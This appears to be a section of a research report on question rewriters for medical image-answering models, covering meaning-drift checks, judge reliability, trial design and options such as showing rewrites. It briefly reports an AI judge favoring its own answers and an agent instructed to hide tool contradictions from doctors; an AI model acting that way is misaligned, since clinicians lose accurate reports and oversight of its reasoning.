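Embedding similarity, the cosine measure behind the drift score for image-generation prompts, can give synonyms high scores. Models learn embeddings largely from the contexts in which words appear, so "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" get similar embeddings. But "left" and "right" also appear in similar contexts, so a rewrite that swaps them can still score high.

Sadanandan and Behzadan originally used this method to filter the paraphrases in PSF-Med. They computed the embeddings with BioClinicalBERT, a model for clinical text, and kept pairs with a similarity above 0.90. They chose this cutoff after two people inspected 100 pairs, judged those above 0.90 to be equivalent, with 94% agreement, and found that the meaning often changed below 0.85.

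Among the pairs that passed, the average similarity was 0.966 when the VLM's answer flipped and 0.969 when it did not. With so many pairs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too small to predict whether a particular pair will flip. Because this comparison is about flips, it doesn't show whether embeddings detect drift. To test that, researchers would need similarity scores for pairs that clinicians had judged to be the same or different, including pairs that a filter would normally remove.

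Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared five kinds of paraphrase and found that those with a greater average distance between embeddings flipped answers more often, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation depends entirely on paraphrases with negation patterns, which had the greatest distance and by far the highest flip rate. Among the other four kinds, scope changes had the smallest distance but the highest flip rate.

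A stricter similarity cutoff doesn't resolve ambiguous terms. Sadanandan and Behzadan required a similarity above 0.95 for their collection of 158 clear flips, but some accepted pairs still equate "collapsed lung" with pneumothorax and others with atelectasis.

Alkaeed and colleagues argue that embeddings are unsuitable for checking whether a rewritten question keeps its meaning, because they often miss changes in negation, timing and severity. In their example, "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score despite having opposite meanings. They recommend testing for entailment instead.

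### Testing what each version implies

Statement A entails statement B if B must be true whenever A is true. A question is neither true nor false, but a yes/no question can be converted into the statement a person makes by answering "yes". Two such questions have the same meaning only if each statement entails the other.

The surgical doctor's question, "Is the left base any worse than on Tuesday?", becomes "The left base is worse than on Tuesday." The table compares this statement with four possible rewrites.

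| Rewrite, as a statement | Does the original entail it? | Does it entail the original? | Effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The left lung base looks worse today than on Tuesday" | Yes | Yes | Keeps the meaning |
| "At least one lung base is worse than on Tuesday" | Yes | No | Drops the side |
| "The left base is much worse than on Tuesday" | No | Yes | Adds a degree of severity |
| "Pneumonia is present" | No | No | Replaces the question |

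Developers need to test entailment in both directions. Checking only whether the original entails the rewrite would miss dropped details, and checking only the reverse would miss added ones. Which direction fails also helps developers identify what went wrong.

The method can still miss an added presupposition. "Is there pneumonia at the left base?" and "Is the patient's pneumonia at the left base?" have the answer "yes" for exactly the same patients, so the corresponding statements entail each other. But if the patient has no pneumonia, only the first question has a straightforward answer, because the second assumes that the patient has it. Open questions, such as "What is causing the shadow?", are even harder to test because they don't correspond to a single statement.

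Alkaeed and colleagues used entailment in a study of text-only models:

1. GPT-4o-mini reworded 200 exam questions in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Its instructions forbade any change to the facts, including negation, timing, side and severity.
2. Three models trained to recognize entailment compared each of the 2,000 rewordings with its original. To pass, a rewording needed an entailment probability of at least 0.85 in both directions, and a low probability of contradiction, from at least two of the three models. This left 1,776.
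3. Two language models and one clinician reviewed these independently. The language models rejected 23 and the clinician rejected 15.
4. The clinician then reviewed the 23 that the language models had rejected and restored 8, leaving a final set of 1,761.

The clinician accepted 99% of the rewordings that passed the entailment test, which suggests that few serious changes got through. But nobody reviewed the 224 that failed, so the study doesn't show how many good paraphrases the test discarded. If it mostly discarded those that differed most from the original wording, the final set underestimates how much wording affects a model. Alkaeed and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't measure agreement between clinicians because they relied on only one.

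The 99% can't be applied directly to a clinical rewriter either, because GPT-4o-mini had to preserve every detail and could leave the text alone if a change was unsafe. A rewriter that has to fit each question into a template can't leave the text alone.

On average, the 16 models changed between 7% and 17% of their answers across the approved rewordings, and changing how the question was framed was consistently among the most disruptive edits. Because a clinician had approved the rewordings as keeping the original meaning, these changes are better evidence that the models are unstable than changes on unchecked paraphrases would be.

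### A language model as the judge

Sadanandan and Behzadan later replaced their similarity filter with a language-model judge, which applied their rule about every possible chest X-ray as a two-way entailment test. The judge can use medical knowledge that word overlap ignores. It doesn't examine every possible X-ray, so its output is an informed guess about whether a counterexample exists.

The rule is also clearest for yes/no questions, and saillab later counted only 12,791 of the collection's 26,850 questions as such.

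A second language model agreed with the judge on 458 of 500 pairs (91.6%). This shows that the verdicts don't depend much on the choice of model, but not that they are correct. If both models assumed that "collapsed lung" always means pneumothorax, they would agree on every pair that contained this mistake.

Raw agreement can also look impressive when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that each model accepted 90% of pairs at random. They would agree on

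0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two judges, corrects for this:

κ = (0.916 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.53.

If each model accepted only half of the pairs, the same 91.6% agreement would give a kappa of 0.83. We can therefore learn little about a judge's quality from the percentage alone.

Singh and colleagues report both percent agreement and kappa for language models that judged whether a retelling of a patient's case had added anything medically relevant. Agreement of 86.8% between two judges corresponded to a kappa of 0.70, and agreement of 78.9% to only 0.51. The findings also depended on which judge was used. With the strictest, only 8 of the 1,000 cases had no relevant addition in either patient-narrated version.

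*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) describes a better way to check such judges. Three language models decided whether 500 answers to questions about medical images meant the same as the reference answers. A human expert reviewed all 55 answers on which the models disagreed, all 35 they unanimously accepted, and 35 of those they unanimously rejected. The expert agreed with 69 of the 70 unanimous verdicts reviewed.

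This is encouraging, but the counts imply that the models unanimously rejected about 410 of the 500 answers. Many of those were probably obvious mismatches. Rewritten questions are usually harder to judge, because a rewrite can sound right even when it differs from the original in one word.

A judge can wrongly accept or wrongly reject an answer. In the same study, GPT-5 often rejected harmless rewordings, such as "no disease" for "none". The researchers considered wrong acceptances worse because they inflate the measured accuracy. The same priority makes sense when judging rewrites, because the system can still use the original question if the judge rejects a good rewrite.

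### The missing negations in PSF-Med

The PSF-Med judge rejected 93.3% of paraphrases with negation patterns, even though the model that wrote them had been told to keep the meaning. If those rejections were correct, that instruction is a poor safeguard for questions that involve negation.

But if the 16,714 that the paper's appendix still lists were the 6.7% that survived, the researchers would have started with

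16,714 / 0.067 ≈ 249,000

negation paraphrases. They generated three to five paraphrases per question, so 26,850 questions could have produced at most about 134,000 paraphrases of all kinds. The two figures can't describe the same set.

The 93.3% may come from a smaller sample, or it may cover only outright negations, while the appendix also counts milder changes such as "Is there any sign of X?" The appendix may also be partly out of date, since it still describes the old similarity filter. The table supports this too, because it lists exactly 26,850 synonym paraphrases, one for every question. That would be surprising if the judge had rejected any, unless the researchers dropped the questions concerned.

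Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human review would strengthen their validation. On its leaderboard in August 2026, saillab mentioned a clinician audit of 1,200 pairs but did not give the result.

### Real queries that a model rewrote

Researchers sometimes use a rewriter to prepare the test itself. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compiled a final set of 620 questions from those doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a text-based service that answers clinical questions. In blinded comparisons, 149 physicians rated OpenEvidence's answers above those of three general-purpose models.

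Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote every question to protect privacy and comply with user agreements. It was told to write a "slightly different, but equivalent" question that kept the core meaning and difficulty and changed only very minor details. The physicians saw the rewritten question above the answers, and Feng and colleagues describe no check that it still matched the doctor's original question.

Drift in meaning would weaken the claim that the questions are the ones doctors actually ask. It would not make the comparison between the four systems unfair, because they all answered the same rewritten questions. Anyone testing a new system on the published questions can mark its answers only against the rewritten versions.

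One question in the set asks how to manage a score of 4 out of 10 on a test of a baby's condition before birth. If the doctor had typed 6 and the model had changed it to 4, treating the number as a minor detail, the rewritten question would describe a more worrying result. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out without a check.

A study of this kind should have people who are allowed to see the original questions compare a random sample of them with the rewrites and report how many changed in meaning. The sample should include many questions about particular patients, because these contain more details that a rewrite could lose and made up half of the questions that Feng and colleagues sampled. The researchers could also run the systems on both versions of some questions to see whether rewriting changes their ranking. Rewriting could favor one system, for example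 by removing shorthand that another system handles better.

### How to run a sound trial

A trial of a rewriter for a VLM needs the original questions, the rewritten prompts, and clinicians who compare them without being influenced by the answers. It could work like this:

1. Researchers collect questions exactly as clinicians typed them, with whatever context the rewriter receives. They also ask each clinician soon afterwards what they wanted to know.
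2. They run the rewriter and save the exact prompt that the VLM receives.
3. At least two other clinicians independently label each original and its rewrite as "same", "different" or "unsure". If they choose "different", they describe a patient for whom the correct answers would differ.
4. Radiologists who have seen neither the rewrites nor the VLM's answers determine the correct answer to each original question from the images and the patient's record.
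5. The VLM answers both the original question and the rewritten prompt. The researchers mark both answers against the correct answer to the original question.

The clinicians in step 3 should not see the VLM's answers, because a convincing answer could make a poor rewrite look acceptable. It is also better to hide the image. If both questions have the same answer for the patient shown, a clinician might accept a rewrite that fails for other patients.

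*GRASP* (2026), which introduces a training method for medical VLMs, uses a blinding procedure that would be useful here. Two physicians checked a language-model judge's verdicts on 200 pairs of answers. They saw the image, the question and both answers, but not the judge's verdict or which model had written the answer. Of 70 pairs that the judge had called the same, both physicians gave the same definite label to 67, and for 66 of those they agreed with the judge.

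Leaving out the other three is reasonable when checking a judge, but researchers testing a rewriter should report the "unsure" pairs separately, because these may be the ambiguous questions that a rewriter is most likely to change.

More than one clinician should judge whether each original question and its rewrite match. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians who rated the same pair of answers were within one point of each other on a five-point scale about three-quarters of the time. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the five qualities they rated, and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. Judging whether two questions match may be easier than rating answers, but a trial should measure this. Researchers can also add pairs with deliberate changes, such as "left" for "right", to see how often clinicians miss them.

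An invented trial with 400 questions shows why the marking matters. Suppose the clinicians find that the rewriter preserved the meaning of 360 and changed it in the other 40. The table shows how many answers are correct.

| Prompt and answer key | Same meaning (360) | Changed meaning (40) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, marked against the original | 252 | 28 | 280 (70%) |
| Rewritten prompt, marked against the rewrite | 288 | 32 | 320 (80%) |
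| Rewritten prompt, marked against the original | 288 | 18 | 306 (76.5%) |

The rewriter raises the overall score by 6.5 points, not the 10 points that scoring against the wrong answer key suggests. On the 40 questions it changed, correct answers fall from 28 to 18. Those patients would have been better off without the rewriter, but the overall score does not show this.

The trial also has to be large enough to detect uncommon drift. If clinicians find no drift in 300 pairs, the true rate could still be about 1%, or two questions a day in a hospital where doctors ask 200. If only 30 of those pairs involve a comparison with an earlier image, the rate for that kind of question could be as high as about 10%. Researchers should therefore include extra questions about changes over time, left or right side, and ruling out disease, and report the results for each kind separately.

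Researchers can use the pairs clinicians have labeled to test an automated judge, which could then check far more rewrites than clinicians have time for. The judge should be a different model from the one that does the rewriting. When Feng and colleagues had language models repeat the physicians' ratings, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings of the four systems correlated slightly negatively with the physicians'.

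A judge can agree well with clinicians overall and still be unreliable on some criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison in which the best of five language-model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. For rewritten questions, the criteria could include side, timing, negation and certainty. For example, a judge might catch every swapped side but still accept a rewrite that changes "?pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

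## Showing the rewrite, asking the clinician or leaving the question alone

A trial can estimate how often a rewriter changes the meaning of questions, but it can't show whether that has happened to the question on a doctor's screen. The table gives six ways a system can deal with that risk when a rewriter has turned the surgical doctor's question, "Is the left base any worse than on Tuesday?", into "Is pneumonia present in this chest radiograph?"

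| Response | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rewritten prompt with the answer | The switch to pneumonia, if the doctor reads the prompt | Changes the doctor overlooks | A few seconds of reading |
| Ask the doctor to confirm the prompt first | The same switch, before there is an answer to trust | Changes the doctor confirms out of habit | A pause before every answer |
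| Ask a clarifying question | Ambiguities the rewriter recognizes | Mistakes the rewriter makes confidently | An interruption, and a delay if the doctor has walked away |
| Send the original question along with the rewrite | Details the rewriter dropped | Conflicts that the VLM resolves wrongly | A longer prompt, but none of the doctor's time |
| Run both versions and compare the answers | Changes that alter this patient's answer | Changes that happen not to | A second run of the VLM |
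| Leave the question alone | All question drift | The VLM's trouble with the original wording | None |

### Showing what the model was asked

The simplest way to disclose a rewritten question is to include its subject in the answer. "No pneumonia on today's X-ray" takes only slightly longer to read than "No", and a doctor who asked about a change since Tuesday has a fair chance of noticing that it answers a different question.

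Omissions are harder to notice, so a system could also list what the rewriter left out: "Not used: left base, comparison with Tuesday, fever after surgery." Software could draft this list by comparing the words in the two versions. But that comparison would also pick up words the rewriter had only replaced with synonyms, and doctors might stop reading a list whose entries are usually harmless.

A clinician who notices a mismatch may not correct it. Libretto's users, for example, seldom made major edits to generated instructions, even faulty ones. Pressing a button to send the original question instead would take a busy doctor less effort than editing the rewrite in a text box.

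A complete log is less useful for this purpose. Roschewitz and colleagues record every step that RadAgent takes, and they imagine a clinician questioning the finished report, for example by asking for an outline of a pleural effusion to check that the effusion is real. This helps a doctor who already doubts a finding, but one who accepts a plain "No" is unlikely to open the log.

### Confirmation and clarifying questions

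The system can ask the doctor to confirm the rewritten prompt before the VLM runs. If a hospital's doctors ask 200 questions a day and each confirmation takes five seconds, they spend about 17 minutes a day on it in total. The larger problem is that if 95 of every 100 prompts are fine, doctors learn to click "yes" without reading them.

In an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) wanted agents to agree with users on what the agents may do, but warned against limits so narrow that users have to confirm trivial steps and start to approve everything automatically. A rewriter could follow the same principle by asking the clinician to confirm only when it has dropped a side, a date or a negation from the question, or added a diagnosis.

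A clarifying question is more specific. The surgical doctor might see, "Compare with Tuesday's X-ray, or describe today's only?" One way to decide when to ask is to compare the expected costs. Asking is worthwhile if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the rewriter's best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose the doctor needs 10 seconds to answer, and a wrong guess wastes five minutes before somebody notices it. The rewriter should then ask whenever p is above 10/300, or about 3%. If a wrong guess could delay treatment, L is much larger and the threshold is lower.

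The weak point is p, because the rewriter has to estimate it. "Any worse than on Tuesday" is not especially ambiguous. A rewriter that turns it into a question about pneumonia has probably not detected that it is guessing, so it would not ask the clinician.

The wording of the clarifying question can also influence the answer. A doctor who suspects pneumonia but wanted to know about any change may still say yes to "Do you mean pneumonia?" A question with several options, including "none of these", is less likely to steer the doctor.

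### RadAgent's instruction not to ask

RadAgent never asks the clinician for clarification. Its standing instructions include "Do not ask the doctor to provide more information" and tell it to use its tools instead. That sentence comes right after advice on what to do when a tool requests a scan that RadAgent has already supplied, so the developers may mainly have wanted to stop it from passing such requests on to the doctor. They give no reason in the instructions.

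There is a reasonable case for the rule. RadAgent's main job is to write a full report, and its checklist already specifies what to cover. Most of the information it needs is in the scan, which its tools can search. If a doctor had to answer questions during a report, using RadAgent might save little work compared with reading the scan.

Having the agent ask clinicians questions would also make training and testing awkward. Roschewitz and colleagues trained the agent for 150 steps, with six examples per step and eight attempts at each example. No clinician could answer questions during all 7,200 attempts. A language model could have played the clinician, but the agent might then have learned to ask whatever that model answered most helpfully.

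The rule is harder to defend when a doctor asks something specific. In that case, RadAgent's instructions are to consider the precise question when it chooses tools. But only the doctor knows whether "worse" meant more fluid, more collapse or either, and a tool that measures fluid can't establish that. If RadAgent also has no access to Tuesday's image, following the rule means answering without the comparison.

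A better rule would have the agent use its tools to find missing facts about the scan, and ask the doctor when the meaning of the question is unclear. If nobody can answer, as in an automated test, the agent could state its assumption and continue.

### Acting on what somebody probably meant

The same problem arises whenever a model carries out a loosely worded request. It may take the words too literally to be useful, or interpret them so freely that it does something nobody asked for.

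OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions to understand what people intend, and stay faithful to that intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the document covers how models should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what a person wants.

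*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that takes instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. A model may therefore predict what a person would decide after more thought and raise the matter, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the person has already made.

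On the surgical ward, this would let a rewriter infer from the fever that the doctor may be worried about pneumonia. It could suggest a second question about pneumonia, or add one and label it as the rewriter's, but it should not replace the doctor's question without telling anyone. Similarly, under the new guidance on context as Mowshowitz describes it, models should use information about a person without overriding the details of the request.

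The guidance leaves much unspecified. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. Under the 2025 version, models were supposed to give a safe guess when a person's intent was unclear, state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". They were also supposed to avoid trivial questions and assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. That assumption helps little here, because an average person would not ask a doctor's question about a lung base.

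The 2025 version gave firmer guidance on possible slips, such as a forgotten "not", where a model should lean toward asking before it does anything with serious consequences. If a doctor types "Is there now pneumothorax?", a rewriter can't reliably determine whether the doctor meant "now" or "no", and choosing wrongly reverses the answer.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's order of authority, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and Mowshowitz reports that this order has not fundamentally changed. If a hospital's software supplier tells an OpenAI model to turn every question into a template, the supplier is the developer and the doctor is at most the user, so the model would normally follow the template. OpenAI also points out that a model running inside another company's software can't determine whether there is a separate user or what that person sees. Therefore only the people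 who design the screen, and not the rewriter, can make sure that the doctor sees the rewritten prompt.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August 2026 change that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a rewritten prompt refers to "the pneumonia at the left base" and there is none, the answer from a VLM that follows such guidance may challenge the premise. This is useful, but it will puzzle a doctor who never mentioned pneumonia unless the screen also shows the rewritten prompt.

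According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on principles and rules of action. A rule such as "never drop the side of the body" is easier to test than good judgement, but somebody has to think of each rule in advance.

### Sending both versions to the model

A system can preserve details that the rewrite drops, without involving the doctor, by sending the VLM the original question along with the rewritten prompt. The best evidence on this comes from text-only models. When Singh and colleagues gave models both the patient's account and a completed form, the models lost fewer of their correct answers than with the form alone.

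| What the model answered from | Correct answers that became wrong | Errors linked to the patient's voice that became correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form alone | 27.5% | 43.4% | 53.1% |
| Account and form | 15.1% | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| Prose rewrite alone | 19.8% | 56.8% | 60.2% |

The first two columns of figures compare each method with answering directly from the patient's account, which was 57.9% accurate overall. The figures for errors linked to the patient's voice cover only cases that a model had answered correctly from the clinical version but wrongly from the patient's.

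Keeping the original account alongside the rewrite prevented a good deal of harm from a poor rewrite but lost some of the benefit of rewriting. The combination was barely more accurate than the account alone. It may still suit a system designed to be cautious, because the original text limits the damage when the rewriter fails badly.

Sending the VLM both the original question and the rewrite doesn't remove anything the rewriter made up. If the original says "?pneumonia" and the rewrite says "patient with pneumonia", the VLM receives two conflicting statements and may follow the wrong one. The combined prompt should therefore label the doctor's words as the question to answer and the rewriter's text as an interpretation that could be wrong. The labels may not work, since telling VLMs to trust the image over the text made little difference.

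### Comparing two answers

Another approach is to run the VLM twice, once with the original question and once with the rewrite, and to warn the doctor if the answers differ. This takes none of the doctor's time unless there is a warning, and the two runs can happen at the same time. But VLMs also change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning.

Suppose a rewriter changes the meaning of 100 questions out of 1,000, and the answers to the original and rewritten questions differ for 35% of those 100 and 7% of the other 900. The 7% is close to the rate at which a paraphrase flipped MedGemma-4B's answers on US X-rays.

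| | Answers differ | Answers agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning changed | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Meaning kept | 63 | 837 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Only 36% of the warnings point to a real change of meaning, and 65 of the 100 changed questions produce no warning. With a model as unstable as RadFM, whose answers flipped on 36.8% of paraphrases, about 330 warnings would be false.

Text-only models can change many of their answers even when the case isn't rewritten. When Singh and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step from the patient's own account, 17.4% of previously correct answers became wrong, almost as many as with the prose rewrite. Many of the changes after a rewrite may therefore have little to do with lost or invented facts.

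A more informative version would also run a few true paraphrases of the original question. If the VLM gives the same answer to every paraphrase but a different one to the rewritten prompt, the rewrite is more likely to have changed the question's meaning. If its answers to the paraphrases differ, the doctor should know that the VLM's answer is unreliable whichever prompt it received. This requires several more runs, and a person or a program has to check the paraphrases. Comparing the questions instead of the answers, for example with an entailment test, takes less work and also works when both answers happen to match.

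A system that compares answers should not then merge them. RadAgent's instructions require it to resolve contradictions between its tools and to keep contradictory information out of the final report, so the doctor never learns that the tools disagreed.

### Limiting how far an edit may go

The remaining option is to rewrite less. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, describe a system that makes small edits to a prompt and leaves it alone if it already looks good. They built it for small general-purpose language models that run on phones and similar devices. It handles only text and has no medical component. It works like this:

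1. Simple rules score the prompt for typos, completeness, fluency and clarity. If the overall quality is high enough, the system sends the prompt on unchanged.
2. Otherwise, the system calls one or more of three specialized language models. The Cleaner corrects typos and grammar, the Paraphraser makes the text easier to read, and the Fact-Adder puts up to three short facts in front of the question.
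3. A further model checks each edit for lost conditions and invented facts. The software then measures how long the edited prompt is and how far it has moved from the original.
4. The system combines the edits that pass. If none do, it sends the original prompt.

The measure of how far an edit has moved is

D = 1 − (0.5 × S + 0.3 × J + 0.2 × T).

S measures how much of the two texts consists of matching stretches of characters, J compares their three-character sequences and pairs of neighboring words, and T compares their individual words, giving less weight to common ones such as "the". D is 0 for identical texts. It rises further if the edit loses more than a fifth of the prompt's numbers, quotations, web addresses and capitalized names. The Cleaner's edits normally pass if D is at most 0.15, and the Paraphraser's if it is at most 0.08. The limit for any edit to a clean prompt is 0.18.

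The formula can be applied to the surgical doctor's full question, "Day 3 after surgery, spiking fevers. Is the left base any worse than on Tuesday?"

| Edit | D | Within the limit of 0.18? |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" becomes "right" | About 0.11 | Yes |
| The second sentence becomes "Has the left lung base got worse since Tuesday?" | About 0.29 | No |
| The whole text becomes "Is pneumonia present in this chest radiograph?" | About 1.0 | No |

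The limit blocks the switch to pneumonia, the worst change in this report's running example. But it also rejects a faithful rewording and, on its own, accepts a rewrite that names the wrong lung. The Paraphraser's stricter limit would normally stop the change of side, and the model that checks the edits might too. Because D depends on spelling and not on meaning, a hospital would need a separate check for words such as "left" and "not".

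A low limit on D also rules out templates, because rewriting a question that a doctor has typed in full as a standard sentence would almost always exceed the limit. Developers have to choose between a low limit and the consistency of templates.

The length limit caps an edited prompt at 2.4 times as many characters as the original. This limits how much background a rewriter can add, but doesn't prevent it from deleting the comparison with Tuesday.

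### When POaaS leaves a prompt alone

Shim and colleagues would rather miss a small improvement than damage a good prompt. Their quality score is

q = 1 − the largest of (typo score, 0.70 − completeness, 0.80 − fluency, 0.70 − clarity),

where negative differences count as zero. The system skips all editing if q is above 0.75 and the typo score is below 0.20.

By these rules, the surgical doctor's question has no faults and goes through unchanged. "Fever, ?pneumonia" also goes through unchanged. It loses points for being short, but its completeness is still 0.65 and its fluency 0.75, so q is 0.95. It keeps the question mark in front of "pneumonia", which is good for the doctor, although the VLM still has to interpret the shorthand.

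Without typos, the published penalties are too small to lower q to 0.75, so a vague question with perfect spelling would always go through unedited. This is hard to reconcile with the test results, where most of the gain on clean prompts came from the Fact-Adder, which is meant to help with incomplete prompts. Either the software that Shim and colleagues tested differed from the published formula, or its typo check flagged typos in text that had none.

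### What POaaS gained

Shim and colleagues tested POaaS with two Llama models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered 500 questions from each of three collections, covering multi-step reasoning, school mathematics and common sense. The researchers also damaged the prompts by deleting words at random or replacing them with unrelated ones.

| Prompts | 3B model, original | 3B model, POaaS | 8B model, original | 8B model, POaaS |
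|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.7% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| 15% of words deleted | 40.2% | 47.6% | 45.6% | 52.8% |
| 15% of words replaced | 48.8% | 54.6% | 55.2% | 59.0% |

On clean prompts, the gains are about 35 and 21 more correct answers out of 1,500. Three optimisers that search for a better general instruction all lowered accuracy on the same questions. The worst reduced the 3B model's average from 63.7% to 48.8%. The comparison puts the optimisers at a disadvantage because each had to use the same small model to write the instructions and answer the questions, but a hospital that runs everything on its own small model would face the same constraint.

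Small corrections helped mainly when the prompts were damaged. With 10% of the words deleted, POaaS raised the 3B model's accuracy by 7.0 points, but by only 0.6 points without the Cleaner. On clean prompts, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but by only 0.5 points without the Fact-Adder. Most of the benefit for clean prompts therefore came from added text, which can become a hint when the question is about a patient.

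Repairing a damaged prompt also involves guessing. The rest of a mathematics problem often shows that a missing word is "each", but the rest of a doctor's question may not show that a missing word is "left". In that case, the Cleaner should leave the gap for the doctor to fill.

POaaS added 0.95 seconds per prompt on average with the 3B model, so a doctor would hardly notice the delay. It also stores the original prompt, the intermediate versions and the decision on each edit. After a wrong answer, a hospital could use such records to find out whether the rewriter had changed the question or the VLM had misread the image.
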